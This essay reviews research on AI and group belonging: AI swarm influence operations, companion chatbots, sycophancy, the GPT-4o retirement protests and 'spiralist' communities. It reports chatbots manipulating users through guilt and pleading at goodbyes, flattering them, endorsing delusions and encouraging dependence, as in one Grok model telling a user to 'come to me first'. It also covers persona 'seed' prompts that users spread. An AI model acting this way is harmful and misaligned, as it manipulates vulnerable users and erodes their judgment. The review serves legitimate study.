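Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that such accounts could soon work together on a large scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents also adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Jonas Kunst, one of the paper's co-authors, also worked on the experiment about immigration and group boundaries.

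Schroeder and colleagues are most concerned about what they call synthetic consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what their peers seem to think, and they treat many independent opinions as better evidence than one. This makes sense when forty farmers have each worked out what the limit would cost them, but forty accounts with one operator are no more informative than a single account. A swarm could also plant the same claim in opposing communities, so that it seems to have support on all sides. They suggest that over a longer period a swarm could alter a community's language, symbols and identity.

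Schroeder and colleagues write that these harms depend largely on whether platforms reward coordinated posting, and that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying on verified news outlets. They also give an example that partly weakens their case. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute such limits partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI could reduce. But cheaper posts wouldn't necessarily reach more people. Agents that talk to people inside communities might, if the communities accept them.

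The argument is more convincing for false norms than for new loyalties. The farmer already identifies with farmers, so fake accounts need only misrepresent what farmers think. In the experiment with partisan chatbots, one short conversation with an openly artificial chatbot changed where people placed the other party. To make someone loyal to an invented group, the accounts would also have to create the attachment. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) has since simulated influence campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but the population they influenced was also simulated.

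### Influence operations in 2025 and 2026

Operators have begun to use some of these capabilities. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (2026), Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported for The New York Times that Iran, China and groups in Israel had released hundreds of AI agents on social media. The agents opened fake accounts and posted about politics with minimal human involvement, though the reporters described the campaigns as crude. A month later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still treated swarms that win credibility inside online communities as a plausible scenario.

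Other operations have imitated ordinary group members, but with more human involvement. *PromptPasta*, a report by the social media analytics company Alethea, describes a network on X whose posts opened with phrases such as "As a conservative". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably at a Chinese company with government clients, who posed as American workers, students and mothers. One of their planning documents recommended believable everyday personas that interact with one another so that the attention looks genuine. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi and the Russian network Rybar.

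| Operation | What the accounts did | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump network on X | Posted as conservatives from particular states | 4.7 million views in total |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Spread hostile memes and hashtags | Usually no engagement on X; at most 108 views for a meme on the art site Pixiv |
| Rybar | Posted comments through accounts that seemed to come from different parts of the world | Tens of thousands of views for some posts, almost none for others |
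| Campaign about data centres | Posed as Americans worried about electricity costs | Little or no engagement |

Volume alone did not bring the campaign against Takaichi an audience, even though it belonged to a wider Chinese effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Rybar did better because it already had an audience. OpenAI found that posts from the same AI-generated batch got very different numbers of views, probably because some of the accounts were much more popular than others. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

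Large numbers of views or replies can mislead because bots can produce them. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate view counts before the US midterm elections. The total for the pro-Trump network comes from The Insider, which also reports 123,000 replies, but a reply can come from another bot. Futurism reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NBC News such accounts are there "to just be occasionally seen". Seeing them occasionally could still make an opinion look more common than it is.

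None of these figures shows that anyone joined, identified with or acted for a simulated group. The nearest case is a romance scam described in OpenAI's February 2026 report. Its operators, probably in Cambodia, sent Indonesian men to a fake dating platform, where AI-generated announcements congratulated invented clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. The men then paid for their own missions. OpenAI estimates that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though it could not verify the scammers' own figures. The invented clients may have made the payments seem normal, but the men paid for romance and rewards, and flirtatious chatbots and human "mentors" pressed them to continue.

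Investigators could also be missing successful operations, because they can describe only the ones they catch. Someone who reads posts by forty fake farmers and comes to feel at home among them, but never posts, leaves little trace. Stronger evidence would have to come from the people an operation reached. It might show, for example, that real farmers joined a group the fake accounts had set up, called themselves members and went to a protest the group had announced.

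## Companionship and agreement as ways to keep users engaged

A single chatbot might be enough to make a lonely farmer feel less alone, even without the forty fake farmers who can make the dairy farmer feel part of a crowd. Suppose this lonely farmer lives alone, starts talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings, and one night mentions a quarrel with a brother. The chatbot replies warmly and takes the farmer's side, so the next night the farmer tells it more. After a few months, the farmer finds it easier to open the app than to phone the brother.

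People who want to belong may confide in a chatbot, become attached to it because its replies are warm and agreeing, and keep coming back. If the time they spend with it replaces time with other people, they may need it even more. Companies that profit from long use have little reason to interrupt this cycle. Good evidence shows that agreeing replies make people feel understood, but the evidence that users then withdraw from other people is much weaker.

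In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that 12% of American teenagers and more than 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. Many young people also say they find it easier to discuss their mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist.

### When "you and I" becomes "we"

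A user who says "we" about a chatbot may mean only "the two of us", whereas a group identity requires a category that other people could also belong to. In the minimal group experiments, schoolboys favoured others they couldn't identify just because they shared a group label. Someone attached to one chatbot has no such reason to favour another user of the same app.

A user's bond with a chatbot becomes a group identity when the user starts to sort other people by whether they share it. The user might come to think that people who talk to AI see things that neighbours miss, and trust a stranger more for being one of those people. A chatbot could encourage this by contrasting "people like us" with everyone else, and users could also encourage it themselves by forming communities. Identity fusion with the chatbot would be a borderline case, because the tie is very strong but is to only one partner.

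Not every attachment to a chatbot is a group identity. Attachment gives the chatbot influence over the user, like the influence a friend has when asking for a signature on a petition, but it doesn't necessarily change how the user sees other people. None of the companionship studies below measured whether users felt they and the chatbot belonged to a group.

### Who looks for companionship

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, first circulated as *The Rise of AI Companions*), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

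A subgroup of 237 people also shared their chats. About 80% of the sessions included requests for emotional or social support, and 68% included romantic role-play. Some of this was fiction in which the user played a character, so the chats alone aren't enough to tell how many people had become attached.

The survey gives some support to the first steps of the loop. People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use, and more willing to share personal information with chatbots. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. Single people were slightly less likely than others to name it.

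Zhang and colleagues found that people who mainly wanted companionship from chatbots reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. Among all users, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being. People with small social networks tended to feel worse, and the study found no evidence that companionship use weakened this link, although it should have if chatbots made up for missing friends. These are correlations from a single survey, and people who were already unhappy may be more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship.

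### Feeling understood

Experiments give better evidence about the effect of warm, agreeing replies. In one of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, Americans said they wanted much more emotional support from someone close to them than from an AI system (d = 0.77). In another, people discussed a personal problem with either a neutral chatbot or one that researchers had instructed to agree with the user. They felt the agreeing chatbot gave more emotional support (d = 0.54) but no more useful information. After a similar conversation in a third study, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18).

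In the longest study, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 participants to use no chatbot or to have 12 conversations with an agreeing, neutral or challenging one. The conversations were about doubtful choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm. People felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

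They also rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). But they spent no less time with other people, so the study does not support the last step of the loop. Three weeks may be too short to see that effect, since someone who finds friends less satisfying might not see them less until much later. The drop in satisfaction is also uncertain, because it was an exploratory result and the people without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys, so their satisfaction in the meantime is unknown.

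The effects were no stronger in people with weaker social ties. This counts against the prediction, drawn from Brewer's theory, that lonely users would be the most receptive. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure fusion, so their study does not test Gomez's proposal that people fuse with those who understand them.

### The problem of who chooses heavy use

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial with less clear results. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants received $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being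 on ChatGPT* (2025). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socializing, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

The first version of Fang and colleagues' paper reported that voice chatbots had some advantages over text, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever type of chatbot they used. In the first version's analysis, these people were lonelier, socialized less, depended more on the chatbot and used it more compulsively.

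The researchers randomly assigned a voice but let people decide how long to talk. They adjusted for each person's scores at the start, so the result doesn't simply mean that heavy users were lonelier to begin with. But this adjustment can't account for events during the study. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

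The trial allows a rough check of whether extra minutes make people lonelier. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who used text, but the revised analysis found no significant difference in loneliness. This is weak evidence against harm, because the groups differed by less than two minutes a day and the voice could have had benefits that offset any harm from the extra time.

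Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly during the four-week study by Fang and colleagues. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the changes. An automated classifier also found that, in text conversations, an average of about 23% of ChatGPT's messages reminded users of the value of human connection.

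Most of these people were also very different from the lonely farmer. They talked to a general assistant for about five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. A more useful trial would recruit people who already spend hours with a companion, and pay a randomly chosen half of them to use it less.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

A company can also keep people in a conversation by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before sending a farewell, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

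The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, gave none, which shows that a companion app can avoid such replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish; including it gives 31%. The abstract calls the farewells "real", but real users did not write them, so the audit shows how the apps reply rather than how many users receive manipulative replies. It also can't show whether the companies wanted these replies, because a character based on a possessive lover may plead with users to stay without any instruction to keep them online.

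The researchers then tested whether the replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and say goodbye. They randomly assigned Jessie's reply, after which participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
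| Wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the friendly goodbye did. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement is large mainly because people sent almost no messages after a friendly goodbye. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

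That reply relied on curiosity, while the reply that appealed most directly to attachment kept people for the shortest time. One participant answered that Jessie was about to "stop existing lol". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people follow the manners of human conversation with a chatbot than that a feeling of belonging keeps them talking to it. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to a companion for months.

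These tactics may not even benefit the companies that use them. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies also made people more inclined to stop using an app and to criticize it to others, and that needy or coercive language had the worst effects. A company that measures only the length of conversations would miss these effects.

### Agreement in quarrels and political arguments

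The farmer's chatbot offered sympathy and also took the farmer's side against the brother. Chatbots tend to agree with whichever side they hear. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter, and is likely to be told yes either way. This tendency can grow over long conversations when a chatbot stores details about the user, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*.

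*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, one interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. If the farmer reacted the same way, the chatbot's agreement could reduce the farmer's contact with other people, even if the chatbot never asked for more of the farmer's time.

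However, in a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that an agreeing chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The studies measured different reactions and may also have used different kinds of comparison chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes Cheng and colleagues' as anti-sycophantic, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral one. Some of the apparent harm from agreement in Cheng and colleagues' work could therefore be a benefit of being challenged.

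The same difficulty arises with political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the opposite.

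| | Rathje and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,285 in three experiments | 1,500 in one experiment |
| Task | Discuss gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare | Make decisions, such as how to invest or share money, drawn from 30 tasks |
| Chatbots | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, mostly with instructions to agree or disagree | One about as sycophantic as the average model, and a version with instructions to be more so |
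| Comparison | In the first two experiments, a chat about cats and dogs | No chat |
| Outcome | How extreme and certain each person's attitude was | The gap between the choices of people who had first leaned in opposite directions |

The results conflict less than the titles suggest, because neither team found that an ordinary chatbot made people more extreme overall. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points, but GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between choices by 0.22 standard deviations. Making it more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

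Both teams also found signs that information influences users' views more than flattery does. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's first leaning than against it, yet it still raised enough other points to change people's minds. It also made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, also described in Hedrih's (2026) *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, some chatbots offered facts and others only agreed or disagreed. Views became more extreme when a sycophantic chatbot supplied facts for the user's side than when a disagreeable one supplied facts against it. Without facts, there was no such difference, and agreement mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

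The tasks probably explain much of the remaining difference. Someone deciding how to split a small investment has only just started to lean one way and may welcome a reason to change their mind. Opinions on abortion are older and often tied to a political identity, so people have more reason to welcome support for them. Conlon and Schwardmann included a task on public policy, but most of their decisions had little to do with any group.

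Neither result is evidence about affective polarization, since a farmer could become more certain that the fertilizer limit is wrong without disliking the officials who wrote it. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) notes the Financial Times' data editor's argument that AI systems tend to move people toward mainstream and expert opinion, but that argument is also about beliefs rather than loyalties.

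Users seem to like chatbots that agree with them, but only up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one, often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy. Commercial pressure may therefore keep chatbots agreeable without making them increasingly so.

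### Agreement that sustains delusions

A few users have come to believe plainly false things after long conversations with chatbots. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose in *An Echo Chamber of One* that sycophancy and humanlike design allow a user and a chatbot to strengthen each other's unusual ideas. They acknowledge that the evidence so far is mostly media reports, case reports and early observational data.

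In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this process in 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. Many of these people believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

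The researchers then built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades with every turn. They measured influence in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for a message to lose half its influence.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
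|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When a user endorsed a delusion, the chatbot was very likely to join in, but this direct effect mostly faded after a few turns. The chatbot's own earlier messages had a weaker effect on what it wrote next, but that effect lasted longer and built up. If this is right, training a chatbot not to flatter users would solve only part of the problem, because it would also need to be able to abandon a false idea it had already endorsed.

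The model predicted the messages much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This shows that the chatbot's delusional messages tended to come before the user's, but not that they caused the user's. A long conversation about one strange theory would produce some of the same pattern because the subject stayed the same. Most human raters also disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. Most of the 19 people came from a support group for those who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the results can't show how often ordinary users have such conversations.

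### How models respond to growing attachment

Chatbots differ considerably in how far they go along with a user who becomes attached to them. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026. In each of 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, a language model played one of four users, such as a widowed retiree. In some conversations, the user did one of three things: treat the chatbot as increasingly human, become emotionally attached to it, or rely on it for decisions. In others, the user did all three or, as a control, none of them.

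Two other language models scored the replies on a scale from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user), with 1 as neutral. According to the main judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average across all the conversations (0.14) and an older fast version of xAI's Grok had the highest (0.99). The highest average is about neutral, but it includes the control conversations. When users escalated in all three ways, the Grok models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn. One Grok model told a user who was relying on it for decisions to "come to me first".

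Models from the same company tended to behave alike, whatever their size. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training choices matter more than size, and that companies could therefore reduce the problem.

The ranking is more reliable than the scores. The main judge was a Claude model that had also played the user, which could have biased the results towards the Claude models being judged. But the other judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order. Its scores were much closer together, with the highest average 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times for the Claude judge. In 10 of 24 comparisons, the two judges' scores also gave different results on whether escalation had a significant effect.

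The test covers only attachment that the user initiates, so a model could score well and still plead with users who say goodbye. Its twelve-turn conversations are also short compared with months of daily use. In a trial run of 36 turns, the older Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved" and supported the user's choice to live entirely for the model. No real person took part in these conversations, so the scores can't show whether such replies would make the lonely farmer more attached or less likely to phone the brother.

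## User communities that form around a chatbot

Suppose a lonely farmer who spends evenings talking to a companion chatbot looks online for others who do the same, and finds a forum full of them. The forum has a name for such people, advice for newcomers and prepared replies to anyone who mocks them. If the farmer comes to think "I'm one of these people", a private attachment has become a social identity. The members together can also meet Tajfel and Turner's definition of a group.

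Chatbot users form groups in much the same way as football fans and stamp collectors. But their shared interest is a product that a company can change or withdraw overnight. The chatbot can also write some of the group's texts.

### People with AI partners

The Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is for people in relationships with chatbots of any gender. It had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied it in *My Boyfriend is AI*. They collected 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, grouped them by meaning, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 label each one for features such as emotional tone, benefits and harms. ChatGPT was the partner named in 36.7% of the posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, which are both companion services.

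Newcomers tend to introduce themselves similarly. They often say they read the forum for a long time before posting, then give the chatbot's name, describe its personality and explain how they started talking to it. Many stress that they weren't looking for an AI partner and that the relationship grew out of work or a creative project. Some add that they aren't lonely. These introductions make a private relationship public and show later newcomers what a typical member is like.

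The moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious because they think it derails the forum. Outside certain threads, they also require posts to be at least 95% human-written. As a result, people write most of what the group says about itself, although members do quote their chatbots and share pictures made with them.

Hostile outsiders have also helped define the group. Some members discovered the forum through posts elsewhere on Reddit that attacked it, and one described being shocked and relieved to find similar people. Another turned a message mocking the idea of marrying a robot into a celebratory picture. About 11% of posts argued for wider acceptance of AI relationships. One member imagined gathering everyone with such a bond in one place and called them "a city's worth" of people.

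The table shows how often posts mentioned particular effects of having an AI companion.

| Effect | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 12.2% |
| Support at any time | 11.9% |
| Better mental health | 6.2% |
| Emotional dependence or addiction | 9.5% |
| Confusion about what is real | 4.6% |
| Avoidance of human relationships | 4.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.7% |
| Clear benefit overall | 25.4% |
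| Clear harm overall | 3.0% |

These are shares of posts, not of people. Even if every post came from a different member, those who posted would make up less than 6% of the members. Reddit supplied only top-ranked posts, and a forum that welcomes happy stories probably ranks them highly. People who had a bad experience may have left or never joined. Members may also have been harmed without mentioning it in their posts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe 72.1% of users as single in their overview, but their detailed results show that this figure includes posts that didn't mention a partner. The labels are also uncertain, because a second language model agreed only moderately with Claude's.

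### Support for isolated people

The forum may give isolated people contact with other humans, which a chatbot can't. Members sought reassurance about their relationships in 28.5% of posts and offered one another help in 18.6%. Some wrote that they had hidden the relationship from family and friends and felt distant from their own lives until they found the group. One reported that talking to a chatbot left them more energy for human friends. Members also argued that harassing them to drive them back to human company only makes isolated people more isolated.

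That argument is plausible, and it would hold even if the chatbots did some harm. But a group that protects its members from ridicule may also make it harder for them to voice doubts. Only 1.9% of posts warned others about risks, which could mean that members rarely saw problems or that they felt unable to raise them. Reported effects on human relationships were mixed, with 3.1% of all posts describing an improvement and 2.0% describing damage.

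The study can't show whether joining the forum made anyone less lonely. The loneliness figure in the table refers to the AI companion, not the forum. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow people with AI partners who join a forum and similar people who don't.

### Fans of existing characters

Character.AI users often arrive already identifying with a group. Bhat (2025) points out in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* that the service lets people talk to versions of fictional characters and celebrities they already love, whereas relationships on Replika start from nothing. Someone who has spent years among fans of a video game can therefore talk to the game's characters without joining a new group.

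Character.AI's official forum, r/CharacterAI, had about 1.6 million members in 2025. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 discussions posted there between October 2022 and March 2025. Three researchers developed themes from a sample of 400, and GPT-4o mini applied them to the rest. About 13% of the discussions mentioned using characters for romance, friendship or family life, 11% for managing emotions and 8% for taking part in fan fiction.

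In this study, "identity" mostly refers to the identities that users develop for themselves and their characters in chats, rather than to membership of the forum. Users edited a character's replies until it behaved like the original, or tried out an identity different from their everyday one. One wrote that using male pronouns with the chatbots had helped them realize they were transgender. Others described comfort during a dark period, but users also reported failing at school because of constant use, or grief when a creator deleted a favourite character.

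Ma and colleagues report emotional attachment in 19.8% of the discussions, which is probably too high. In the 400 discussions that the researchers also checked themselves, they found emotional outcomes in 33, while GPT-4o mini found them in 74. About 2.5% of all discussions were about embarrassment, often the user's fear that someone they knew would see the chats. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, by contrast, join in by announcing their relationships, though usually under pseudonyms.

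Much of the discussion on r/CharacterAI is about getting the product to work. The most common theme, in 23% of discussions, was whether chatbots could follow the conversation and remember what had happened. Similarly, *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) found that only 45% of 5,504 posts across eight companion communities on Reddit concerned the poster's own relationship with a chatbot, even though the search terms favoured language about relationships. A forum's size is therefore a poor guide to how many of its members feel attached to a chatbot or to one another.

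Character.AI provided the product and the official forum, r/CharacterAI, while fans brought many of the characters and customs with them. Some users also believed that other people's chats had trained the characters to behave in certain ways, such as acting dominant. Whether or not they were right, this belief makes a private conversation seem like part of something the whole community is building.

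### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, posting petitions, testimonials and farewells to named companions. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

The dispute continued because users could not always tell which model they were talking to. In September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Protest posts peaked around that date, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

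*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. Two researchers read every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that without GPT-4o, a companion called Rui was no longer Rui. Another thanked OpenAI for restoring the model and added, "We are a family."

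That "we" could mean the users, or the users and their chatbots. Neither this study nor the larger one that followed measured whether people who used the hashtag identified with one another. Some may only have wanted a product back.

Lai argues that users' private grievances became a collective protest about rights because they could no longer choose their model. The data fit this explanation but support it only weakly. Of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. But only 31 posts used such strong language, and posts that complained of losing a choice in milder terms were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since someone who complains that a company forced a change on them is already close to talking about consent.

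*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a longer period of the protest, using 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classified the posts. The table covers the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count towards up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts with a reason |
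|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style or quality of the replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support or a history of working together | 11.4% |

Of the 27,560 protest posts that made a demand, 58% asked only for things other than the model's return, such as an explanation from OpenAI or more control over changes. About 13% objected to stigma, such as descriptions of users as addicted or delusional. These objections are the clearest sign of a group identity in Wu's data, because people who object to an insult against "GPT-4o users" are defending the users as a group as well as the product.

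These figures have wide margins of error. Wu has so far published checks for the reasons, using 200 posts, but not for the demands. The 6,270 accounts posted about ten times each on average, so a few busy accounts could have had a large influence. In Lai's sample, 381 accounts produced all the posts. People who preferred GPT-5 or quietly moved to another service had little reason to use the hashtag, which may partly explain why only 2.3% of the posts Wu classified were mainly about alternatives. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, members exchanged detailed guides to recreating a companion on a new model.

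OpenAI probably did the most to create this group, though there is no sign that it meant to. It caused strangers to suffer the same loss on the same day and gave them a common opponent. Under Brewer's account of perceived threat, they would then draw a sharper line between "us" and "them". The loss also resembles the shared painful experiences that may produce identity fusion, but neither study measured fusion.

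Some of OpenAI's public statements may have deepened the conflict. At the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November, an employee posted that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it "dies soon".

GPT-4o's role is harder to establish because neither study examined the users' chats. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can influence its users until they oppose its withdrawal. This could happen without the model asking anyone to campaign, simply because people want to keep something they like.

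### Spiralism

In the groups that outsiders often call "spiralist", chatbots wrote much more of the shared material. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described a common pattern. Users reported that their chatbot had "awakened", then posted a long declaration written by its persona. They called the human and the persona a "dyad", and the human sometimes received a title such as "Flamebearer". The declarations repeatedly discussed spirals, recursion and self-awareness, and often included rows of alchemical symbols.

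Many users then helped others have the same experience. They shared "seeds", short prompts intended to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that save a particular persona so a user can restore it. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and found they worked about half the time. A commenter on Lopez's post reported recreating one persona on models from several companies, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it.

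A shared source could explain much of the similarity between these texts, without a leader or a plan. Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) notes that some language models drift towards spiritual themes even when they talk only to each other. Thousands of people who ask similar models about consciousness could therefore receive similar answers without having any contact. If they later compare their answers, they may take the similarity as independent confirmation, much as a newcomer might misread agreement among forty accounts run by one operator.

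Pollak and colleagues suggest why a persona might come to seem real so quickly. They draw on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studied how people in charismatic churches learn to hear God's voice. Worshippers usually practice for months, imagining both sides of the conversation. A chatbot provides the other side immediately, usually without a pastor or fellow worshipper to offer guidance. People then write at length about their experiences, post what they have written and find others whose writing resembles theirs. This is a hypothesis, and its description of the groups' shared vocabulary relies partly on Lopez, so it is not independent evidence that the pattern exists.

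The role of OpenAI's product changes is also uncertain. Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, and suspects that a 27 March update to GPT-4o caused the rise. According to Pollak and colleagues, some people in these communities see ChatGPT's excessive sycophancy in April as their turning point. ChatGPT also gained memory of past chats that month. These changes came within weeks of each other, and the date of a Reddit post doesn't show when its author's conversations began to change.

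Lopez calls a persona "parasitic" when it harms users and leads them to spread it. One commenter objected that people who believe a chatbot is sentient may think they are helping a vulnerable being, which would be misguided altruism rather than infection. Lopez replied that many also seem to enjoy feeling special for being part of a new era from the start. That motive is familiar from other movements, and it fits Brewer's view that small, distinctive groups satisfy people best. It also explains why the texts spread, so there is no need to assume that a persona wants to survive. Users copy texts they find meaningful, and they most often copy those that include a request to pass them on.

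Rejection by outsiders also helped these communities form. Ordinary forums quickly shut down the flood of AI-written posts, and Lopez found that this often prompted users to set up their own forums.

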